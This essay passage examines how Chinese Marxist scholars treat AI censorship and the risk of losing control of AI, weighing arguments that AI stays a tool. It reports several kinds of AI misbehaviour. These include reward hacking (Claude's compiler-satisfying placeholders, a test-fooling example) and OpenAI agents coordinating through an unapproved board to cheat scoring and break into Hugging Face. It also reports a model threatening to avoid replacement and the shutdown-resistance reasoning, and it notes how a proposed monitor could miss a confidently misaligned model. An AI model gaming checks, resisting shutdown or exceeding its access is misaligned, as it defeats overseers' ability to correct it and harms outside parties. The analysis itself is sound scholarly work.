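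This shows that the standard does more than censor, but its political categories are very broad. "Harming the national image" could cover a true report of a famine, whereas a rule against defamation usually allows true statements. Pressure to comply may also affect ordinary information. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

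The effect of the rules themselves is less certain. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one in the comparison whose tested version came out before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of academic research, and Pan and Xu accept that this might explain the difference.

### When the model is Chinese

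DeepSeek is a good test of the argument about foreign models because its R1 model, released in January 2025, rivaled the best American ones. The company also helped draft the current standard. If foreign control were Chinese scholars' only concern, their students' switch to DeepSeek would have resolved it.

Jiang Guangxue and Zheng Fangyuan (蒋广学 and 郑方圆, 2026), two officials at Peking University, write about DeepSeek and similar systems in *基于 AI"情绪价值"功能风险审视的高校网络思政治理*. They describe students who confide in chatbots and treat them as mentors, and note that the models learned from huge amounts of unverified internet text. They want universities to build specialized models they can control. Zhang Guoqi and Duan Ganghui think that general models such as DeepSeek lack the depth that political education needs.

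Two other articles from schools of Marxism welcome DeepSeek with reservations. Ma Junfeng and Zhao Haiyun (2025), in *DeepSeek's Technological Cognitive Crisis and Future Outlook*, credit it with making knowledge more widely available but warn of "pseudo-empowerment". Wang Yakun and Shen Xiaorong (2025), in *DeepSeek-like Generative Artificial Intelligence Empowering the Teaching of Ideological and Political Courses*, expect it to improve teaching, learning and assessment, and also discuss its risks.

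Switching from ChatGPT to DeepSeek removes only the foreign owner and the foreign raters, so some of the original argument still applies. Chinese developers also train on foreign text, so foreign ideas can still enter their models. A fluent reply from DeepSeek sounds as authoritative as one from ChatGPT, and the student still can't see who chose the data or rated the drafts. DeepSeek is also a private company, so everything Liu Weibing says about capital applies to it.

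The argument that survives is mostly a general one about hidden influence, and it applies to any government or company that controls a model. By that argument, the student should be as suspicious of an answer that praises "whole-process people's democracy" as of one that criticizes it, because in both cases someone chose the model's training text and preferences without telling her. Liu Weibing doesn't draw this conclusion. His remedy is the socialist application of AI, in which the party's leadership keeps capital under control and "core socialist values" guide the design. He also proposes letting algorithms check one another, holding developers to account and teaching people to judge what they read online. The last two could help the student whoever controlled the model, but party leadership would only replace one hidden set of preferences with another.

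He could reply that the two sets of preferences aren't equivalent, because the party represents the people's interests while a company represents its owners'. But nothing in his analysis of data and algorithms supports this claim about the party, and the analysis gives readers who doubt the claim good reasons to distrust both models.

At least one Chinese author, Wang Ke, has moved away from tight control. *Reconstruction of Geopolitical Discourse Power by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends securing critical capabilities instead of pursuing complete "technological sovereignty", and replacing direct guidance of opinion with "cognitive resilience". If cognitive resilience means teaching the student to compare several sources, it would protect her against a misleading answer from either country's model.

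In Zeng's account, DeepSeek's success also made the United States feel insecure, much as ChatGPT had alarmed China two years earlier. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes Chinese models as instruments of the Communist Party's political control and criticizes their developers for pricing them to undercut American competitors. These charges are close to what Wang Qianyi wrote about "digital colonization", though they are directed at a different country.

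Anyone can now build on Chinese models. A company in Jakarta could put DeepSeek inside a travel app without asking it about politics. Someone would have to notice that the app wouldn't discuss one section of the Great Wall before the company could retrain the model or choose a different host.

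## Arguments that set loss of control aside

The Chinese standard for chatbots leaves out the danger of losing control of AI. Some Chinese Marxists have considered this danger and concluded that it is unreal or secondary. Some of them argue that people can control whatever they create, others that the fear confuses automatic machines with autonomous ones, and others that the danger lies in capitalism and will disappear with it.

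### Wang Weiguang on creation and control

Wang Weiguang (王伟光), a former president of CASS, gave two talks on AI in April and July 2026 and turned them into an article for the journal *Marxist Philosophy*. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), *Limitations of AI ‘Intelligence’ and Marxist Philosophy*, the abstract moves from the nature of thought to the control of machines:

1. Human thought reflects social existence and grows out of social and historical practice.
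2. AI lacks the social character, the grounding in practice, the history, the cultural transmission and the self-awareness of human thought.
3. AI is a product of human labor and ingenuity.
4. AI can greatly surpass human thought and replace it in more and more activities, but it will hardly replace it completely, because human thought keeps developing too.
5. Social systems constrain how people invent, develop and use AI.
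6. Therefore humanity, which is capable of creating AI, "will surely also be capable of controlling it".

The conclusion depends mostly on the premise that people made AI, but making something doesn't guarantee control over it. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program he had written to spread quietly across the internet. He misjudged how often it would copy itself, and it brought thousands of computers to a halt. A friend helped him send out instructions for stopping it, but the program had clogged the network so badly that the instructions arrived too late. Morris understood his code far better than any developer understands a large model.

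Wang Weiguang could answer that he is talking about humanity, not one student. Other programmers got rid of Morris's program within days. Boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century, until engineers and governments worked out how to build and inspect them. This is the best case for his optimism, but people could learn from boiler explosions because each one was local and boilers didn't change while inspectors studied them. If AI can greatly surpass human thought, as Wang's own fourth premise holds, it is harder to learn about by trial and error.

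The second premise may count against his conclusion. A hired translator follows her employer's directions partly because she needs her wages, cares what colleagues think of her and could be sued. These social means of control work on her because she has the social character that Wang says AI lacks. Li Ling and colleagues similarly wrote that punishment can't affect software. AI developers therefore have to find other means of control, which AI's lack of social character doesn't provide.

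Wang Shuixing drew the same inference in his 2022 article. He wrote that people who can create AI can certainly create institutions to govern it, and he called this the attitude that historical materialists should have. The attitude may be useful, but that does not make it true. He also classed the "singularity" and the "end of humanity" as "counterfactual" risks, a term he took from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens. But Giddens applied it to dangers such as nuclear war, which nobody can demonstrate without suffering them, and did not mean that they were unfounded. In a footnote, Wang Shuixing quotes a more practical warning from the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who worries that people will give AI systems too much autonomy before they understand the systems' weaknesses.

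Wang Weiguang can also be read more modestly, as claiming that people can control AI, not that they will. Chinese officials tend to describe control as a task. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, that people must keep AI under their control and that it should be a trustworthy tool, as China Radio International's Korean service (2026) reported. Two days earlier the party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, had carried a commentary by Wen Ping (文平, 2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具*, whose title means "Let technology always remain a human tool", an appeal that would be unnecessary if technology were certain to remain one.

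The view that AI is a tool doesn't require Wang Weiguang's certainty either. Jiang Yong (江勇, 2026), who teaches in a school of Marxism in Nanjing, writes in *人工智能治理的伦理意蕴* that AI has no purposes of its own and remains a tool however capable it becomes. He then quotes Marx's remark that everything in our time seems to contain its opposite, and concludes that AI could become a new factor in worsening injustice and loss of control (失控), and that the danger increases with AI's power. If Wang means only that people could control AI with enough effort, Jiang can agree with him, but then Wang's argument gives no reason to worry less.

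### The critique of the singularity

The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and goes on improving faster than people can follow. In *基于ChatGPT的人工智能奇点论反思*, Lin Anlei and Wang Yanhua (林安蕾 and 王艳华, 2024) respond to the revival of this idea after ChatGPT and make three charges against those who believe in it.

Arguments that set loss of control aside begin with the nature of intelligence. According to Lin and Wang Yanhua, singularity theorists assume that the world is number and that humans are machines. They argue that both assumptions reduce reality to an abstraction, so comparing computing power can't show that machines have surpassed people.

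Singularity theorists compare data to experience and algorithms to consciousness. Lin and Wang Yanhua also object to this comparison, because it leaves out the social and historical content of human intelligence. They conclude that the theorists have mistaken the automaticity (自动性) of machines for the autonomy (自主性) of people. By autonomy they seem to mean deciding what to aim at, which a washing machine does not do even though it runs by itself.

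Finally, they say that singularity theorists notice that technology can make people worth less and worry about mass unemployment, but overlook its cause, which is that the logic of capital governs how technology develops.

The criticism of computing power is valid for some forecasts. Ray Kurzweil, for example, dated the singularity largely by projecting the growth of computing power, and a faster chip doesn't by itself plan or understand anything. But the distinction between automatic and autonomous machines doesn't justify setting loss of control aside, because an automatic machine can also get out of control. On August 1, 2012, a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and one attempt to fix the problem made it worse. The program had no aims of its own and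 was much simpler than a large model.

Lin and Wang Yanhua could point out that Knight was using the program to make money, and that without competition for profit nobody would let software trade at such speed. That is a good explanation of why Knight used the program but a poor one of what went wrong, since the owner of the capital was also the victim.

They also treat unemployment as the singularity theorists' concern, which leaves out the older worry about losing control of the machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who described runaway machine intelligence in 1965, wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A critique of AI's effect on jobs does not address whether that condition would be met.

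Two other authors make a broader charge of mystification. Liu Fangxi, who calls AI a social mechanical brain, thinks it is idealism to mistake the social power in AI for a nonhuman one. This is a serious accusation among Marxists, who use "idealism" to mean treating ideas as independent of material life. Yang Jianlei (杨建磊, 2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, wants to free AI from the myth of the "quasi-subject" (类主体) and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic errors. Yet Yang also writes that machines have developed from tools that passively execute orders into agents that perceive, decide and actively cooperate. If so, rejecting the myth still leaves open the question of what these agents will decide.

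### Blaming the social system

The argument about capitalism extends the thesis of socialist application from the distribution of AI's benefits to its dangers. It has four steps:

- AI's risks come from how people apply it.
- The mode of production, meaning above all who owns what, determines how people apply it.
- Under capitalism people apply AI for profit, so their own products come to rule them.
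- Under socialism people apply AI for everyone's benefit, so socialist institutions remove the danger.

In *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？*, Yuan Wei (袁伟, 2021) supports the first two steps of the argument and writes that whether AI will rule or serve humanity, the question in the title, depends on the mode of production. In *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*, Liu Haijun (刘海军, 2021) follows the argument to its conclusion, writing that capitalist competition leaves people enslaved by things and that only socialist public ownership offers a way out.

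"Enslaved by things" usually refers to capital's power over workers, not to machines that no longer obey. The abstract of Xu Jingyi's (徐景一, 2025) *马克思机器体系理论视域下人工智能技术资本主义应用困境研究* gives a typical list of dangers: extreme exploitation of gig workers, waves of unemployment, a flight of capital from the real economy and growing inequality. These are serious problems, and ownership plausibly affects all of them. But the list doesn't include an agent that evades its operators, so showing that socialism would solve every problem on it wouldn't address loss of control.

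In *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society, a Community with a Shared Future*, which the Marxism Research Network posted in English in March 2026, Wang Shuixing writes that applying AI by the logic of capital "may pose existential risks to humanity". He also quotes a warning that AI may endanger "the very existence of humanity itself". This is a large change from 2022, when he called the end of humanity a counterfactual risk, but he attributes the danger entirely to capital. In his view, people who fear AI really fear its malicious use or its excessive use for profit. He writes that algorithms express the intentions of capital in a capitalist society, while in a socialist one they combine with the collective will of the people and so inevitably serve everyone.

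The weak point is the word "inevitably", because a system built for the common good may not pursue it if the builders described that good badly. Soviet factories had no private owners, but in 1959 Nikita Khrushchev complained that they made chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan measured output in tons. This could have happened even if everyone involved wanted well-lit homes. A planning ministry that told an AI agent to raise some figure would face the same difficulty, though factory managers at least knew what a chandelier was for and could be embarrassed by making a bad one.

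A defender could make the weaker claim that socialist institutions might not prevent such errors, but could remove the pressure to release a system before anyone understands it, and so leave time to correct mistakes. I. J. Good's condition would be easier to meet without a race. Li Dehao (李德豪), who runs a digital-industry research institute in Guangdong, gave some support to this view in the same July 2026 People's Daily interview in which Zhu Konglin described machines that make decisions. Li said that some business models now involve giving agents lasting goals, such as running a business by themselves and continuously generating revenue. Companies have an obvious motive to do this. The weaker claim is plausible, though a government that feared falling behind a rival state would also be under pressure to hurry.

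Even if socialism did remove the danger, it would have to do so everywhere, because a dangerous agent released in California could reach computers in Shanghai no matter who owned them. Wang Shuixing expects capitalism and socialism to coexist for a long time, and he asks how humanity should deal with the existential risks of capitalist AI in the meantime. His answer is global governance in the spirit of a "community with a shared future for mankind", the party's phrase for its vision of world order. Such cooperation might help, but it would have to deal with dangerous agents before the change of system that is supposed to make them safe.

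The view that society shapes AI can also lead to more alarm. Tang Shiqi (唐士其, 2026), dean of international studies at Peking University, argues in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* that AI learns from what people have written and so mirrors how they think. Since people still control, deceive, rob and hate one another and go to war, he expects AI's thinking to reflect these relations. Until people form truly humane relations among themselves, he writes, their relations with AI will be complicated and dangerous, and he exempts no existing country from this warning. He openly asks whether humanity can keep its ruling position in the world.

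### From "not a subject" to "controllable"

Several of these arguments depend on the idea that something without a mind or purposes of its own necessarily remains under human control. In *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵*, published in *Qiushi* in November, Zhou Guoping (周国平, 2026) writes that people's basic attitude to AI depends on whether it has, or could have, consciousness. He sees no clear sign that it will, so he regards AI as a machine, not a new species. Wang Xingfu also linked the danger to consciousness in 2023, asking whether an AI with humanlike consciousness but without human limits on memory and stamina would dethrone people.

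Whether something is a subject and whether people can stop it are separate questions, and every combination of answers occurs:

| | People can easily stop it | People can't easily stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | A prisoner in a cell | An army in revolt |
| **Not a subject** | A loom | Morris's program in 1988 |

A badly specified goal can make a system hard to control. Developers want an agent to do a job well, but they can train and test it only on what they can measure, such as the number of checks a program passes. A higher score usually reflects better work, except when the agent finds a way to raise the score without doing the work. In the Bun port, for instance, Claude put in placeholders that would have satisfied the compiler.

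Suppose one in every 1,000 approaches fools the test, and fooling it earns a higher score than doing the task properly. An agent that tries 10 approaches at random and keeps the best-scoring one will cheat about 1 percent of the time. If it tries 5,000, it will cheat more than 99 percent of the time, because the chance of missing every such approach is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or less than 1 percent. Real agents don't search at random, and developers can add better tests. But the example shows how a stronger search can make the result worse even if the machine has no consciousness or needs.

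The same reasoning explains why a system might resist a shutdown without fearing it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone has switched it off. If the robot can foresee this and has a way to prevent it, preventing it is part of the best plan for getting the coffee. Developers may be able to train a robot to accept being switched off, but they have to do so deliberately, because a robot without a survival instinct won't necessarily accept it.

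Deciding who is responsible for a system doesn't stop it. Defenders of the tool view can say that a bad specification is a human mistake, like loading a cart so badly that it tips over, and they are right that the person is at fault. Morris was also to blame for his program, but a court convicted him long after it had done its damage.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' behavior for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days in total at OpenAI.

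The agents worked in sandboxes, closed computing environments that should have kept them apart. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 of them used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat. They found a way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and 700 agents joined it.

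The agents didn't have to be conscious, have needs or be superintelligent to do any of this. Pursuing a score is enough to explain why they cheated, although it may not be the whole explanation. Hundreds of them were able to coordinate an attack through their message board, whether or not it counts as a social relation in Marx's sense.

The incident was at most a limited loss of control. The agents acted against their developer's intentions for days, but the incident did end. Wang Weiguang could cite that in his favor, but he would also have to explain why the company that created and owned the agents didn't prevent the attack, although it had every reason to.

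A Marxist would probably reply that OpenAI is a private company in a race, and that such a company will run huge numbers of agents with too little supervision. That may well be true, but the break-in earned OpenAI nothing, so the agents weren't directly serving capital's interests. A state laboratory would also have to score its agents, and agents prepared to deceive a private scoring system would probably deceive a public one too.

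### The automatic subject and the sorcerer

Marx held that something without a mind can rule people. In the first volume of *Capital*, he writes that value turns into an "automatic subject" (自动的主体) as it passes from money into commodities and back into more money. English readers can easily miss this because the 1887 translation says instead that value takes on "an automatically active character". Marx makes value the subject of the process even though it doesn't think or want anything, and he treats the capitalist as its personification, who gives it a consciousness and a will.

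Competition drove the translation firms, for example, to buy a model, which left them all worse off. An owner who disliked this could sell the firm, but the buyer would face the same pressure. This is alienation on the scale of a society, because people carry out every step but the process as a whole directs them.

In the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels compare bourgeois society to a sorcerer "no longer able to control the powers of the nether world" that he has called up. They were referring to productive forces and economic crises, in which people go hungry because factories have produced too much. The image recalls Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to stop it. The broom isn't malicious and has no use for the water. In the 1960s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the same tale to warn about machines that carry out a purpose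 literally.

Marxists therefore already have a theory of mindless human creations that rule their makers, and it undermines the arguments for setting loss of control aside. Capital, too, is a product of human labor and has no self-awareness, but Marx didn't conclude from this that people controlled it. He expected them to gain control eventually, by abolishing it. If Wang Weiguang's confidence about AI is of the same kind, it is a hope about the end of a long struggle. Marx's phrase "automatic subject" also undermines Lin and Wang Yanhua's distinction between the two terms, because it implies that something automatic can act as a subject, at least in its effects.

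The comparison between capital and AI agents has limits. Capital acts only through people, so a general strike or a new law can halt it, and everyone could in principle stop believing in money. Once an agent is running, its steps don't depend on anyone's decisions. People can cut its power, but only if they notice the problem in time and know where the agent is. Capital's one aim, growth, is also well known, whereas an agent's training may have given it aims that its developers haven't discovered. Marx's theory shows that something mindless can control people, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a particular machine is to do so.

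In one case the two kinds of danger would coincide. Suppose the owner of a translation firm gives an agent a bank account and tells it to keep increasing the balance, as in the business models that Li Dehao describes. The agent rents computing power, sells translations and reinvests the proceeds. It carries out the movement from money to more money that Marx attributed to value, and makes the decisions that used to require a capitalist. If the owner can no longer stop it, capital will no longer be personified by a human, and it will make little practical difference whether capital or the machine is in charge.

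No Chinese author seems to have used the automatic subject or the sorcerer to argue that AI could escape human control, although the literature is large and someone may have. Jiang Yong comes close when he quotes a line about things that contain their opposites from a speech Marx gave in London in 1856. A few sentences later, Marx says that progress seems to end in "endowing material forces with intellectual life" while reducing human life to a material force. Jiang sensibly concludes that people need rules that others can check and enforce, but he doesn't develop the thought about mindless power.

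Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun go further in describing such a power. They think the images of society that automated systems produce have become a force above relations between people. They trace the autonomous structure they see emerging to the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution. The harms they describe are rigid ways of life, mutual surveillance and a loss of meaning. An AI agent that ignores an order to stop is a different kind of harm, but their theory of an autonomous structure could accommodate it more easily than the view that AI is simply a tool.

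## How much attention loss of control receives

Some Chinese Marxists set loss of control aside, but that doesn't show that Marx's vocabulary is the reason. The hypothesis that the Marxist framing draws attention away from the danger implies that these scholars would write about loss of control more often if they used other concepts.

Comparing 100 recent articles on AI from schools of Marxism with 100 from sociology departments would help test the hypothesis that a Marxist framing reduces attention to loss of control. If three articles in each group discussed it, the framing would probably not be the cause. If three from schools of Marxism and 15 from sociology departments did, the hypothesis would be more plausible, although people who worry about loss of control might also avoid careers in schools of Marxism. Authors who used Marx's concepts to warn about loss of control would count against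 the hypothesis, as would Marxists in other countries who took the danger seriously.

### Counts and samples

No published count seems to show how much attention loss of control receives compared with other topics. Most existing counts use software to group articles by shared keywords. Zhang Shan and colleagues (张山, 2024), nursing researchers in Beijing, gathered 1,572 Chinese and 651 English articles on ChatGPT for *基于知识图谱的ChatGPT应用研究热点及对护理教育的启示*. The most common topics were education, communication and the digital economy. In *国内ChatGPT研究特征及研究主题分析*, Zhang Xiaheng (张夏恒, 2024) found four themes in Chinese work on ChatGPT: technology, education, information science and ethics. *基于BERTopic的生成式人工智能主题图谱与演化分析* (2025) divides research on generative AI into 20 topics, with education at the center and risk governance slowly receiving more attention.

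None of these summaries lists labor or alienation among the main themes. Marxist writing therefore seems to be a small part of Chinese research on AI, too small to take much attention away from other topics. Most of the scholars who could be studying loss of control are probably studying AI in classrooms instead.

The counts can't show how often anyone discusses loss of control, because categories like "risk" and "ethics" are too broad. Articles on plagiarism and on a model that resists shutdown could end up in the same category. *基于知识图谱的ChatGPT研究热点与趋势展望*, a similar survey from Hunan University and its school of Marxism, lists risk regulation among the main topics and finds too little work on whether ChatGPT counts as a subject.

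A search of *Studies on Marxism* for labor, alienation and ideology returns four articles on AI from 2024 and 2025, and none of their abstracts mentions loss of control. Xiao Feng writes about objectified labor, Wen Xu about digital-intelligent labor, and Xu Jingyi about the capitalist use of AI. In *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对*, Yang Xiaotong (杨晓彤, 2025) argues that interfaces, training data, algorithms and deepfakes can all carry ideology. A sample this small gives more specific but less reliable evidence than a larger one.

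The search terms made that result more likely, and even a random sample of four articles would be too small. If a fifth of all such articles discussed loss of control, a sample that size would still include none that did about 41 percent of the time (0.8 to the fourth power).

The Shanghai symposium on AI and Marxism in September 2026 had eight speakers. According to Wenhui Bao, they covered the foundations of the theory, AI as a research tool, human development, and regulation through institutions. Zhou Zhiqiang, a former party official at a Shanghai newspaper, warned that technical tools could dissolve the core of Marxist theory. Xie Bingqiang of East China Normal University wanted AI agents to search the classic texts but thought people should never leave interpretation to algorithms. Pan Shiwei argued that socialist values could prevent the alienation that technology causes under capital.

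The newspaper's account doesn't mention loss of control, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier. Someone may have raised the subject, since the account gives most speakers a single sentence. If no one did, the reason may be the meeting's topic, the sinicization of Marxism, rather than a lack of interest in loss of control.

Articles can also mention control without examining it. The abstract of *The Political Economic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* lists AI's effects on value, jobs, consumers, income, globalization and ethics, then says that studying them can help AI develop in a "safe, reliable, controllable" way. It presents control as an aim but doesn't discuss how people might lose it.

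### Qiu Yu on AI's displays of weakness

At least one scholar in a school of Marxism has written about AI's power over its users. In *"强者的武器"* ("The weapon of the strong"), Qiu Yu (邱雨, 2025) of Xi'an Jiaotong University argues that chatbots win trust by showing weakness, for example by stating the date their knowledge ends, telling a patient to see a doctor, or thanking the user for a correction.

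A model may also praise people for what it can't do itself. Qiu describes a Xinhua video in which a user told DeepSeek that its existence made them feel worthless. DeepSeek replied that it was only "tamed snow" (被驯化的雪), while a person could discover the galaxy in a loved one's clumsy kiss. Qiu sees a paradox in such replies, because the more elegantly a model describes its lack of experience, the better it demonstrates its command of language.

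In Qiu's account, users stop seeing the machine as a threat and start to feel needed. When a chatbot offers several options and asks which one suits them best, they feel in charge, although the chatbot chose the options. He calls the possible result a "hegemony of fragility" (脆弱性霸权), in which AI gains influence over decisions by stressing its limits. He wants companies to label these displays of fragility, and regulators to audit how much say people still have.

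However, many of these modest statements are true. A model whose training data ends in March has no data on events in April, and the patient should see a doctor. Qiu treats honest disclosure and calculated modesty as one strategy, and cites no experiment comparing users who saw such statements with users who didn't.

Qiu also leaves it unclear whether the strategy is the company's or the model's. If a company wrote the disclaimers, they are part of its product design. If a model had learned to understate its abilities, it could mislead not only its users but also its developers, who might then release a system they would otherwise have held back. Qiu is concerned with users and doesn't pursue this possibility.

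His argument doesn't depend on Marx's theory of labor or value. He draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour and on Habermas, and his grant is for research on Xi Jinping's statements about guiding public opinion. The article is therefore good evidence that a scholar can raise such worries at a school of Marxism and on a political grant, but it offers little evidence about whether Marx's concepts allow for them.

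### Reverse value alignment

Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue provide better evidence on Marx's concepts, although they work in a school of humanities. Their article *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* describes "reverse value alignment" (逆向价值对齐), in which people start adapting their values to AI instead of adapting AI to theirs.

The process has three stages. First, a model only appears to share human values, because it gives convincing answers in tests, and people accept this because they can't see inside it. Then people who use it every day begin to phrase their questions, and eventually to think, in ways that suit it. Finally, what a machine can compute counts for more than what it can't. Sun and Wang Jue call this an alienation of people by technology, and write that "digital fetishism" is turning into "AI fetishism" (AI拜物教). They think this process can happen without the AI planning it.

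They also cite safety research, including a study in which further training on code made an apparently well-aligned model misbehave in many other ways, and tests at Anthropic in which a model used threats to avoid being replaced. They quote a forecast by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that AI could match people at planning within about five years. They see a contradiction in an industry that admits its models are black boxes but trusts its own control over them.

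This is a clear example of authors moving from alienation to the limits of human control, though most of what they describe isn't loss of control in the strict sense. Only the first stage, in which a model passes tests by deception, involves a system that people might fail to correct. Someone who has come to share a chatbot's values won't want to switch it off, even if the switch works.

As a remedy, they want people to treat AI as an equal subject, at least in theory. They also want AI to learn values through a robot body that senses and acts in the world, because they think instructions and feedback scores flatten human values. Finally, they want to limit its lifespan, abilities, computing power and social influence. A model might learn more about people through a body, but the body would also give it new ways to act. A cap on computing power could help people keep control whoever owned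 the model, without anyone having to settle whether it was a subject. A limit on lifespan is less certain to work, because a model that can deceive its testers might also find a way to keep a copy of itself running.

### The Fudan report

Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, who don't build on Marx, come close to stating the diversion hypothesis. In their July 2026 report, they call the tool view popular but short-sighted and say it easily makes people overlook risks that ordinary tools don't have. They don't single out Marxists for this criticism. They also think ordinary risk management will fail with superintelligence. One of their examples of such risk management is a framework by Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing, which already names loss of control as one of four main kinds of risk.

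Yang Qingfeng and colleagues focus on "ontological risk" (存在论风险), a change in how people exist. They draw on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who described people as living inside shared spheres, such as the one around a mother and child. Their main example is an American man who became attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in 2025 and died by suicide two months later. His father sued Google. The case is about dependence and manipulation, so it is closer to Qiu's subject than to agents that escape their operators.

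Control matters more in the team's proposed remedies. One is a monitor that subtracts a reference model's prediction error from the working model's error on each piece of text and adds up the differences. If the total passes a threshold, the system pauses and a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public takes over. The team wants the monitor to catch at least 90 percent of serious value conflicts.

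Such a monitor might well detect a confused model, but it could miss one that confidently pursued the wrong goal, because that model's predictions wouldn't necessarily get worse.

The team proposes a contract between people and superintelligence that both sides can amend. A person who refuses all AI enhancement would have a vote equal to a superintelligence's. The team reasons that an unequal contract would amount to a command, which people couldn't enforce against something so much stronger than they are. But people couldn't enforce a vote either, and the team doesn't explain why a superintelligence that ignored orders would accept being outvoted.

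Other parts of the report are much less alarming. One table, which sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation, groups value alignment with privacy as a problem that engineers can solve and that won't cause a social crisis. This is hard to reconcile with the team's warnings about superintelligence.

### What officials say

Chinese officials discuss loss of control more directly than many of the Marxists do. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern in this version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. The first version, from 2024, had already raised the possibility of AI one day trying to seize control from people.

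*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) points out that even the content requirements of February 2024 told companies to pay close attention to generative AI's long-term risks. A year later, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as a counterpart to the British and US AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees the launch as part of China's shift toward discussing catastrophic risks more concretely.

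MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and agencies, including a call to ensure that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signals. Some of its examples concern dangers other than loss of control. MIRI notes that when Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 of a "gray rhino", a large threat that people see and ignore, he was talking about reckless competition among countries.

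The party's newspaper, People's Daily, also prints such warnings. In its July 2026 interview, Li Dehao said that an agent with lasting goals and no constraints on its values might act against human interests to reach those goals. He compared developers and users to immature parents of a fast-growing baby. In the same interview, Zhu Konglin rejected both the worship of AI as all-powerful and panic about an "AI threat".

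Marxists who dismiss loss of control are therefore not repeating an official line. Wang Weiguang's certainty that humanity will control AI goes further than the official documents. The framework mentions the danger, but it is only guidance, unlike the security assessment that a chatbot may need before launch.

### Marxists outside China

If Marxism itself led people to neglect loss of control, Marxists should also neglect it where no Communist Party funds the research. Some do, though not all. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Revolutionary Communist International, Morley (2023) compares people who hail the arrival of superintelligence to the sects that awaited the second coming of Christ, and argues that the machine really enslaves people under capitalism.

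Costello (2026), in *Beyond the Hype*, makes a similar argument for the American group Socialist Alternative. Costello calls "artificial intelligence" more of a "clever marketing term" than an accurate description, and explains that these programs adjust their parameters to predict better. That is a fair outline of training, but it doesn't limit what a trained model can do. By the time the article appeared in September 2026, agents built on such models had broken into another company's systems.

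In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, published on October 22 in the American socialist magazine *Cosmonaut*, Villarreal (2026) disagrees with this tendency. Villarreal thinks current methods are on track for artificial general intelligence (machines as capable as people across all tasks), "with all the associated risks". Villarreal expects it by 2040 and complains that left-wing writers usually treat the idea as marketing, hysteria or reactionary ideology.

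Villarreal's targets include a 2025 editorial in the magazine *n+1* that drew on the linguist Emily Bender's description of language models as "stochastic parrots" and predicted that progress would stall. Villarreal answers that AI has since solved well-known open problems in mathematics, and that agents went "rogue" in the Hugging Face break-in. Critics can say that the agents only combined familiar hacking techniques, and Villarreal grants this, but machines could not do that a year earlier.

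Villarreal also borrows the phrase "remainder humanism" from Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines* to describe the habit of defining the human as whatever machines can't do yet. That definition has to shrink each time machines improve. Te Li defined the human this way when he reserved innovation and complex decisions for people, as did Huang Zaisheng when he reserved innovation and intuition.

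Marx's theory helps Villarreal take general AI seriously. Villarreal uses the term "artificial universal machines", inspired by a reading of the labor theory of value in the book *Classical Econophysics*, and asks whether a machine could do any kind of labor. This can be answered without deciding whether the machine is conscious. Villarreal is still mainly interested in what such machines would mean for class struggle, and accepts that there is an AI bubble.

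### Marxism, Chinese institutions or neither

Marxists and non-Marxists have taken both positions, inside China and outside it.

| | Sets the danger aside or plays it down | Takes it seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Marxists in China** | Wang Weiguang, Lin Anlei and Wang Yanhua | Jiang Yong, Wang Xingfu |
| **Marxists elsewhere** | Morley, Costello | Villarreal |
| **Others in China** | Zhou Guoping | Yang Qingfeng and colleagues |
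| **Others elsewhere** | Emily Bender | Yoshua Bengio |

The table shows that Marxists can take loss of control seriously, in China as well as abroad, and that people can dismiss it without relying on Marxism. It doesn't show which position is more common in each group. Costello and Bender both distrust technology companies' advertising, and such distrust is often justified, but it is a mistake to infer that a danger is unreal because a company that profits from AI has talked about it.

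Marxism may still make scholars more likely to neglect loss of control. Those who start by asking who owns a machine will tend to find problems of ownership, and the view that AI is a tool gives them a quick reason to stop there. Chinese institutions strengthen this effect by paying thousands of people to write in Marx's terms. This explanation is plausible, but the samples are too small to confirm it.

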